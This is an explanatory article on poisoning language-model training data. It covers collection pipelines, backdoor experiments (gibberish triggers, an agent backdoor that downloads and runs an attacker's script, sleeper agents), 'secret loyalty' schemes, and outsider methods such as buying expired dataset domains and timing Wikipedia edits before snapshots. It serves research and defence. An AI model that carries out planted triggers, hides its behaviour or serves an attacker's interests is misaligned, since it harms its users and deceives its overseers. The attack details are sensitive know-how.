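# Training-data poisoning through compromised collection pipelines and break-ins at AI developers

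## What is training-data poisoning, and how does data reach a model?

In training-data poisoning, usually shortened to data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Any system that learns from examples is vulnerable. Most current research is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers gather text from a huge number of sources that they don't own or control. An attacker can plant material where a developer is likely to collect it, or break into the computers of a developer or its suppliers and alter the data there.

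A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets: example answers, human judgements about which answer is better, and graded tasks. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as rules. A reviewer who suspects tampering therefore has no code to read and cannot make sense of the parameters by eye, according to OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes software-security advice.

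The collection pipeline is the series of steps that takes data from its source to the training set. The steps include finding data, downloading or buying it, extracting the text, filtering, labelling, storing and mixing. Web pipelines differ in detail but share much the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web text for training. Two public accounts are detailed enough to trace a page through the pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and gives a count at most steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model from the company Reflection. Developers who publish less may do some things differently.

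### A web page on its way to pretraining

A crawler has to fetch a web page before the page can enter a model's training data. Crawlers are programs that follow links and save what they find. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes regular snapshots of a large part of the web. No later step can recover a page the crawler never fetches, as Paris et al. (2026) note in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. The page also has to be online before the developer's cutoff date. The Olmo 3 team used 104 Common Crawl snapshots with a cutoff of 31 December 2024, so a guide to growing tomatoes posted on a small gardening site in 2025 came too late for that model's web data.

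Those snapshots held 252.6 billion documents, many of them duplicates. Software then extracts the running text from each page and removes the page's code, menus and other surrounding elements. The choice of tool affects which text reaches the model. Reflection wrote its own extractor because the open-source ones often corrupted or dropped mathematics and program code.

The Olmo 3 team then applied filtering rules that removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, text full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases and anything not in English. This removed 84.6% of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents. The tomato page probably passes, since it is ordinary English prose and none of these rules tests whether its advice is true.

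The next large cut came from removing duplicates. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A third pass removed long passages that recurred across documents, about 14% of the remaining text. That left 9.7 billion documents, roughly one for every 26 at the start.

Two small classifiers then labelled each remaining page, one with a topic and the other with a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained the quality classifier to tell good chat and question-answering text from ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles those examples, not that it is accurate. Sorting the pages by topic and score gives 480 bins (24 topics times 20 quality bands).

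Mixing determines how much of each bin the model is trained on. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how each performed, and fitted equations to predict which mixture would work best. Pages with high scores may also appear more than once. An illustrative curve in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of pages and uses each page in the top 5% seven times, so a planted page that scored well could appear in the training data several times. The final mixture, which also includes academic documents, code and mathematics, came to 5.93 trillion tokens.

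Reflection took similar steps in a different order. It began with 245 billion raw web pages, some from Common Crawl and some from outside providers, and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Further deduplication, rules and classifiers cut the English text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. Other sources brought the total to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, an average of 1.73 passes over each distinct token.

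Before training began, Reflection saved the whole data mixture in its final order as a fixed artifact, with a record of the source document for every stretch of tokens. A separate job then checked the sources, proportions and token counts. If an intruder altered the data after that, it would differ from a known original. But a poisoned page that the crawler had collected in the normal way would be part of that original, with an accurate record of where it came from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes a procedure for replacing the part of the data not yet used when valuable new data arrives during a run, so the data can still change after training starts.

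*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) provides a small direct check of how likely a crawled page is to reach a training set. It searched FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The two crawls it scanned had captured 36 maze pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. A single page is thin evidence, but it fits the 3.0% that survived when the paper tested a reproduction of FineWeb's filters. Maze pages are generated filler, so carefully written text may survive at a different rate.

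Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, give the question a general form. The inclusion probability, the chance that one piece of planted content ends up in the final training set, is a product of three terms:

P(included) = P(the attacker can place text on the page) × P(crawling and extraction keep it) × P(the filters keep it)

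Each term assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Site owners, crawler operators and developers mostly determine these terms. The attacker has little influence over them but can change the number of attempts. Getting *n* documents into the training set at an inclusion probability of *p* takes about *n*/*p* attempts. A low *p* is less reassuring than it looks because earlier experiments planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents.

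### A bought answer on its way to post-training

Post-training data reaches a model by a different route. Much of it is private, and a good deal comes from data suppliers, outside companies that produce, label or sell training data. For instance, a developer might order an example answer to a hard question about tenancy law. The supplier then finds an expert to write the answer or correct a model's draft.

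*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes what can happen next, in a project where teams of experts built such a dataset. Team members reviewed each answer. A language model rated it for general qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and answers with low ratings went to the team lead for another review. Finally, a language model helped edit the grammar, formatting and style. A person with access at any of these steps could change a sentence, and the final edit comes after the experts have finished checking. The answer must then be sent to the developer and stored until training. OWASP lists the supplier, the transfer and the storage as separate places where an attacker can alter data.

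The same project also produced preference data, from which a model learns which answers people like better, by pairing answers the experts accepted with model answers they had rejected. Other projects ask people to compare answers directly. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each sample independently, and the team then discarded outliers and kept the three judgements that agreed best. This guards reasonably well against one careless or dishonest annotator, but not against somebody who edits the labels afterwards. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes annotators who rate several candidate answers on a five-point scale, starting from a ranking that an existing model suggests. If that model were compromised, it could influence the human labels.

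Graded tasks are the third kind of post-training material. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that a checking program or a judging model marks as correct. Reflection collected several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own generators, then filtered them to nearly one million. It removed tasks with wrong reference answers, missing information or checks that a model could cheat, and removed more as training exposed new faults.

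In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data. Reflection's filtering was fairly strict, but it mainly targeted faulty or exploitable tasks, and a well-made task with a hidden purpose might be neither.

### Backdoors, sabotage and related terms

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular text or circumstance, called the trigger, is present. For example, an assistant might write sound code for everyone except one company's employees, because the company's name in a file triggers flawed code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that the attacker has to put in the model's input from triggers that occur in the victim's normal work.

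Poisoning is easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection, as defined in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026). In that attack, malicious instructions in a web page, email or other outside content enter the model's prompt while it is working. An assistant that opens the page may follow them, but without the page its next answer is normal, because the parameters never changed. Poisoning changes the parameters, so the effect can last long after the planted page has disappeared from the web. OWASP also applies the term "data poisoning" to tampering with documents that a system looks up as it answers, but limiting the term to training data keeps the two problems distinct. One attack can still combine them, for instance when a web page delivers the trigger for a backdoor that poisoning planted months earlier.

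A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising something the target relies on, which in ordinary software is often a shared code package. AI developers also take in data and ready-made models from outside, and some of the software they install runs alongside the training data, where a malicious component could read or change it. Data suppliers are part of the supply chain too, as the 2026 breach of the supplier Mercor showed.

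Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means that information hasn't leaked to unauthorized people, from integrity, which means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority. Stealing a model's parameters breaches confidentiality, and planting a backdoor breaches integrity even if nothing leaks. Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry have given integrity too little attention, while work on protecting model parameters from theft has at least begun.

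They also divide attacks on integrity by purpose. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it comes in several forms:

- A systematic bias, such as a slant towards one government, colours answers across a whole subject. Evaluators can find it by asking many questions on that subject.
- A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, so a test without the trigger shows nothing unusual.
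- A secret loyalty is a standing disposition to advance the attacker's interests in many situations and without any fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the gravest long-term threat because a model that schemes can hide what it is doing. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for it, but might acquire them soon.

OWASP instead calls an attack sabotage if the unwanted behaviour appears on regular inputs, and targeted if it appears only on special inputs. A planted false claim that the model repeats to everyone is therefore sabotage under OWASP's scheme, while a planted political slant counts as subversion for Banerjee and Aarne. Their division by purpose is more useful for understanding what an attacker gains, and OWASP's for judging how hard the damage is to detect.

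### Five levels of access

What an attacker can do depends largely on their access and knowledge, so it makes sense to sort attackers by these instead of by who they are. For example, an intruder with an employee's stolen password has much the same power over the data as the employee.

1. An outsider who knows nothing of the pipeline can publish text widely and hope that some of it gets through.
2. An outsider who knows the pipeline's sources can plant text in the particular sites, code repositories or public datasets that the developer collects.
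3. A compromised supplier can alter answers, labels or tasks before the developer receives them.
4. An attacker with read access inside the developer can learn how it chooses, filters and mixes data, but cannot change any of it there.
5. An attacker with write access inside the developer can change the stored data, the labels, the filters or the mixture directly.

Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's position "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, with no knowledge of the training recipe. Graf and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, but one who can test planted text on publicly released filtering tools.

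The levels of access are not strictly ordered. A supplier can change the data it delivers without knowing what else goes into the training mixture or how heavily its data will be weighted. An intruder with read access cannot change anything in the developer's systems, but can use what they learn there to publish text designed to pass the filters, which turns a breach of confidentiality into an attack on integrity. Write access also varies in scope. Permission to edit a single folder of example answers gives an attacker far less power than control of the program that assembles the final training set.

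## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

As few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, even in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Planting behaviour that is more useful to an attacker has taken far more documents. When researchers planted a harmful command in pretraining data and then trained the models into working agents, 250 documents had no effect, and the strongest result took about 500,000.

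Earlier work measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with the attacker controlling 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model answer in gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over the truth. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean example answers and human preferences, and every attack except the harmful-request one still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were poisoned.

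All of these models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a larger amount of poisoned data was always a larger share. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, which makes a fixed amount of poison a smaller share of the total. If an attack's success depends on the share, attackers have to plant more text for each new generation of models, but if it depends on the amount, the same small batch keeps working and attackers have more places to plant it as the web grows.

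### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run.

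Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, every model ended training with an increase above 200.

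The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing open model, Pythia 6.9B, from its halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but each sample was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly, so this effect probably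 makes little difference to a real attack.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the German switch with over 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a curve fitted to these runs, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which means it barely grows, though slightly different data could produce a different formula. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Lowering it raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

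These behaviours are easy to learn and to measure. An attacker could use gibberish on cue to stop a model from processing certain documents, but not to steal anything or deceive anyone. Souly and colleagues also did not post-train their 72 models, so the figure of 250 applies to models that no developer would release as they are.

### A backdoor in a working agent

Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour: a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite that script long after training, so a single memorised command would give lasting access to new victims' machines. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of the web dataset FineWeb, then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. Post-training had three stages, all on clean data: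 example answers, preferences about safe behaviour, and graded command-line tasks.

The team wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, for example in what looks like a routine technical note, that the trigger calls for the command. The stated rules worked far better. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate on the 4B model after all post-training was 92.7% for the rules and 3.2% for the dialogues.

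Hu and colleagues suggest that a dialogue teaches the model a pattern of response, which later chat training can overwrite, while a stated rule becomes background knowledge that this training does not correct. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, filtering would be harder, because a technical note has none of the chat formatting that makes a fake dialogue easy to spot.

The rare trigger was a string of characters that ordinary text does not contain, so the attacker would have to supply it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's staff would type in the course of their work. After the first stage of post-training, the 4B model reacted to paths that were absent from the poisoned data about as often as to paths that were in it (92.0% and 92.2%), so it had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

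The attack success rates below are for stated rules at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

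The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait while many users trigger the agent many times. The single-attempt rate is the right measure for one encounter. It is 50.9%, but only 1.8% for the rare trigger.

Extra attempts also help less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. In one 4B run with the rare trigger, a single attempt succeeded 3.96% of the time. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, 32 attempts would have succeeded at least once on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20.0%. The backdoor evidently fired repeatedly on some prompts and never on most of the others.

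Results also varied widely between seeds. On a single attempt, the rate for the three 4B models with the ordinary trigger ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. At 1.7B, the rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker with one chance to poison a developer's training run could not predict which of these results they would get.

Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models trained on clean data never produced it. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

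### Does the count or the share decide?

The three studies describe their doses in different units, so the table below gives them all in tokens, with the number of documents where known. The results from Hu and colleagues are for stated rules in 4B models, after post-training and across 32 attempts.

| Study and behaviour | Poison tokens | Documents | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
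| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13B | 420,000 | 250 | 0.00016% | Worked; no post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish, 604M to 7B | 1 million | – | 0.001% | Lasted through post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger | 50,000 | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
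| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger | 100 million | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger | 100 million | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |

In the two newer studies, Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, because they averaged about 200 tokens each rather than 1,680. The fairer comparison is between Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which came to about 420,000 tokens, and Hu and colleagues' 2,500, which came to 500,000. At these nearly equal doses, the gibberish backdoor worked fully, while the command backdoor had almost no effect. Much of that gap probably comes from the command behaviour being harder to teach and from the post-training between poisoning and testing.

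For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues make a strong case that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. They varied the share while holding the number fixed, across several model sizes and two stages of training. Hu and colleagues did not run an equally clean test, and most of their low-dose results come from a single run each. For the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4% at the lowest dose and 0.8% at twenty times that dose, a difference that is probably noise.

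A few additional runs held the number of poisoned documents at 50,000 while the model and the corpus grew together. The rare trigger succeeded on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6B parameters, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. These rates should be roughly equal if success depends only on the number of poisoned documents, and should fall steadily if it depends on their share of the corpus. With one run per size and such large differences between seeds, the results can't settle the question, so they don't yet show that a fixed number of documents will plant a harmful command in a model of any size.

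General damage to a model seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without any trigger and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poison rate:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard smooth models of learning imply that a equals 2, so halving the poison rate would cut Δ to a quarter. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, which the paper attributes to rare examples that account for much of what a model learns. Both constants also changed with model size and training length.

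Halder and colleagues did not hold the count fixed while the corpus grew, so their result does not contradict the one for backdoors. The two might differ because adding clean text dilutes corrupted text that affects the same predictions. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, however, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the planted behaviour.

The answer greatly affects how much poison an attacker needs. To supply 0.1% of the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection's model trained on, an attacker would need 23.8 billion tokens of poison, or about 119 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. The 420,000 tokens of the gibberish attack would make up about one in every 57 million tokens of the same training data.

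### Why a backdoor can survive later training

Training changes a model only in response to the examples in its training data. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, the backdoor never causes an error that training could correct. Later training can still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of learning from the clean examples.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this side effect in a formula. They studied coding agents built on ready-made models that already contained a backdoor. For one small step of clean training:

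backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The learning rate is η. Each g is a gradient, a list of how fast a loss changes as each parameter increases. The dot product is positive if the step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor, and negative if that step weakens the backdoor. If the product is near zero, clean training leaves the backdoor roughly as it was.

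Whether a backdoor survives the start of clean training therefore depends on how strongly the model associates the trigger with the behaviour and whether the training works against that association. Zhan and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. Among models with similar gradients, the attack still succeeded after clean fine-tuning 23% of the time in those with the weakest association and up to 95% of the time in those with the strongest. However, the formula covers only one small training step, and the gradients change as training continues.

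In the main experiment, the backdoor initially had a success rate of 100%. Fine-tuning on clean example tasks cut this to 8% in a 3B model, 20% in a 7B model and 7% in a 30B model. After reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. The grades depended on whether the agent solved a software problem, so they did not specifically discourage the remaining backdoor behavior. In one variant, with the trigger early in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is six more cases in a hundred, and it is unclear whether the increase would happen again.

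In Hu and colleagues' study, clean example answers had the opposite effect. Their 4B models with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, probably because a freshly pretrained model does not yet know how to behave as an agent. The example answers taught it the format for issuing commands, so the planted knowledge could then affect its behavior. Zhan and colleagues started from models that had already learned the backdoor in an agent's format, so fine-tuning could only preserve or weaken it. The later stages changed little in either study. Hu and colleagues measured 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after graded tasks.

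Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour is more effective. In a small test, Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 training examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full set almost eliminated it in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't deliberately target it this way.

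The same reasoning may explain why the harmful-request attack was the only one of four to fail in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Safety training is full of harmful requests and refusals, so it bears directly on that backdoor but has little to do with producing gibberish or repeating a prompt. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models, which often produced incoherent text in response to the trigger, may have been too weak to learn to give a coherent harmful answer.

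*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier study, had suggested that safety training might do little to remove backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show hidden behaviours such as inserting security flaws into code. By Souly and colleagues' account, the backdoors lasted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Fine-tuning on good example answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker in this study had trained the finished model directly on a large amount of malicious data. The study therefore shows that a strongly planted backdoor can be hard to remove, but not that an outsider could plant one that strong by publishing web pages.

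### Are larger models easier or harder to poison?

Larger models mostly learn poisoned behaviour at least as easily as smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets containing up to 2% poisoned data. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, although the evidence for this was only suggestive for backdoors, and the Gemma 2 series appeared to show the reverse. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned data to make models favour various public figures, which worked for more of the figures in a 27B model than in 12B and 4B models.

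Studies disagree on whether larger models are also more likely to keep the behaviour through clean training. Hu and colleagues found that the finished agent's success rate with stated rules rose with each increase in model size, for both triggers. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. Zhan and colleagues saw no steady trend from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that only the attack on private prompts clearly grew stronger with size.

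One possible explanation is how varied the poisoned text was. Hu and colleagues spread their rule over hundreds of thousands of different documents, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each preference. To make up 0.1% of the training data, each pair must have appeared thousands of times in the 1.3B model's training. A larger model can memorise exact wording more easily, and the memorised wording might not carry over to a chat format the model learns later. A smaller model may have picked up a cruder, more general tendency to favour the company's name. This explanation fits the comparison between stated rules and dialogues only loosely, because Hu and colleagues varied the topics and styles of both.

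Clean training may also affect the two behaviours differently. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so ordinary examples of balanced, helpful answers may change it directly. Such examples seldom contain a file path with a certain company's name in it, so they may leave the backdoor alone. If larger models learn better from later training, they would then lose the preference but keep the backdoor. However, Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences, in models of up to 7B, and found that they lasted through post-training with no clear pattern by size. Graf and colleagues took their company pairs from that study. Preferences therefore do not always fade in larger models, and the amount and variety of the text, or the details of post-training, must account for part of the difference between the two studies.

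The experiments also differed in how much training data each model received relative to its size. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens in the main runs, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter at every size. The rise with size in Hu and colleagues' results could therefore be partly due to the larger models receiving fewer tokens per parameter. Larger models are also more capable agents, and may be better at producing an exact command of any kind. Planting both behaviours in the same series of models, with equally varied documents and the same post-training, would show which of these explanations is right.

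Applying these results to the largest commercial models requires a lot of extrapolation. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens, which is about a ninetieth of what Reflection's model was trained on. Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. They expect the danger to be at least as great in frontier models because they saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but three model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast. Many developers now also add a stage of training on mostly high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. Neither team planted a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. A coding assistant that inserts a different, well-hidden flaw into each program would be much harder to catch than one that repeats a fixed command, but it may also take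 much more poisoned data to create.

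## How can an outsider plant data that a developer will collect?

An outsider can buy an expired web address that a dataset still lists, edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots, or post comments on large numbers of ordinary websites. These methods differ mainly in how sure the outsider can be that the data will be collected. The new owner of a listed address knows that anyone who later downloads the dataset will request the poisoned file, but a crawled page picked at random has only about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into a training set. Researchers estimated these chances from measurements and simulations, without poisoning any real dataset.

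### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone training on one has to download the images. Maintainers publish lists because the images can fill several hundred terabytes and because redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. The maintainer sees an image when compiling the list, but the developer trains on whatever the address returns months or years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

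Website owners rent their domain names, the part of a web address that identifies the site, and lose them if they stop paying. Anyone can register a lapsed name and replace the images at any addresses in the dataset that use it. The attacker can't add entries or change captions, because the published list is fixed, but doesn't need to know when a developer will download the images.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images from the nonprofit LAION, and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a list of 747 million from the company Kakao Brain. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, or roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Even on the day Kakao Brain released COYO-700M, an attacker could have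 bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because compiling the list had taken almost a year and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

The attack only works if people still download the images on these lists. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned a "not found" error to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address had requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even by this strict measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

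They also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions can still do damage. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they picked 1,000 entries in a local copy of LAION-400M whose captions mentioned it and replaced the images with a single unrelated picture. They then trained a model that learns to match images with text. Each set of 1,000 images was 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten words together would have cost at most $1,000. The model gave the planted label to six of the ten pictures. A second version of the attack made a safety filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as sexual content. These results come from one trained model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

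Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and the only match belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Split-view poisoning mainly threatens models that learn from images. Text collections such as FineWeb distribute the saved text itself, so a domain's new owner can't alter existing copies. The owner can change what the next crawl collects, but that text has to pass the same filters as any other page.

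### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers build training data from the regular snapshots it offers of all its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot program reaches the article. Editors may repair the live page soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps the poisoned version.

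The timing was fairly easy to predict when Carlini and colleagues studied it. The English snapshot took nearly a day, and several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, also published the start time. The program therefore reached each article about as long after the start as it had in the previous snapshot:

time of copying now ≈ start now + (time of copying last time − start last time)

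Wikimedia didn't publish when each article was copied, but the researchers could infer the time from which edits were in the snapshot and which came just too late. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour.

To see how long a malicious edit would last, they studied 18 months of past edits instead of making any. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to balance two risks, since an early edit may not last until the snapshot and a late one misses it:

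expected share included = average over articles of [edit precedes copying] × P(nobody reverts it before copying)

The bracket equals 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it isn't. With the best timing, the result was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. The researchers kept this estimate cautious by assuming the earliest plausible copying time when judging whether an edit was late and the latest plausible time when judging whether it would survive, and by allowing only one attempt per article. But they chose the best timing with hindsight and ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts.

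At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, and 250 was enough for the simple gibberish backdoor. An organised group might manage this without triggering the site's defences, particularly if the edits were subtle. An attacker could not plant the roughly 500,000 documents behind the strongest command backdoor this way. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so even an attempt on every one of them would yield only about 455,000.

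Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy, so the timing is more predictable. Non-English datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### Are these datasets and snapshots still exposed?

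Six image datasets, including LAION-400M, gained cryptographic hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. These hashes are fingerprints that let a downloader reject an image that has changed, but they protect only downloaders who check them. LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional, and a GitHub copy of the documentation for the most popular download tool lists verification as a setting that users can leave off.

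LAION withdrew its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and reissued a fully revised version in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had already computed hashes for the images in 2023 in response to the poisoning research. The reissued list contains no new links, so its addresses all date from 2022 or earlier and their domains have had years to lapse. People still download the list. LAION's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows 4,269 downloads of one part of it in a month, though some of these may not have led to downloads of the images.

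COYO-700M looks more exposed. The only hash in the entries on Hugging Face's *coyo 700m* page is a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image is resized or recompressed. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft a different image with a matching perceptual hash. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the dataset's code repository in April 2025, according to its *COYO-700M* page, the repository had not changed since November 2022. Older lists generally contain more lapsed domains, so $60 would probably buy a larger share of COYO-700M now than it did in 2023.

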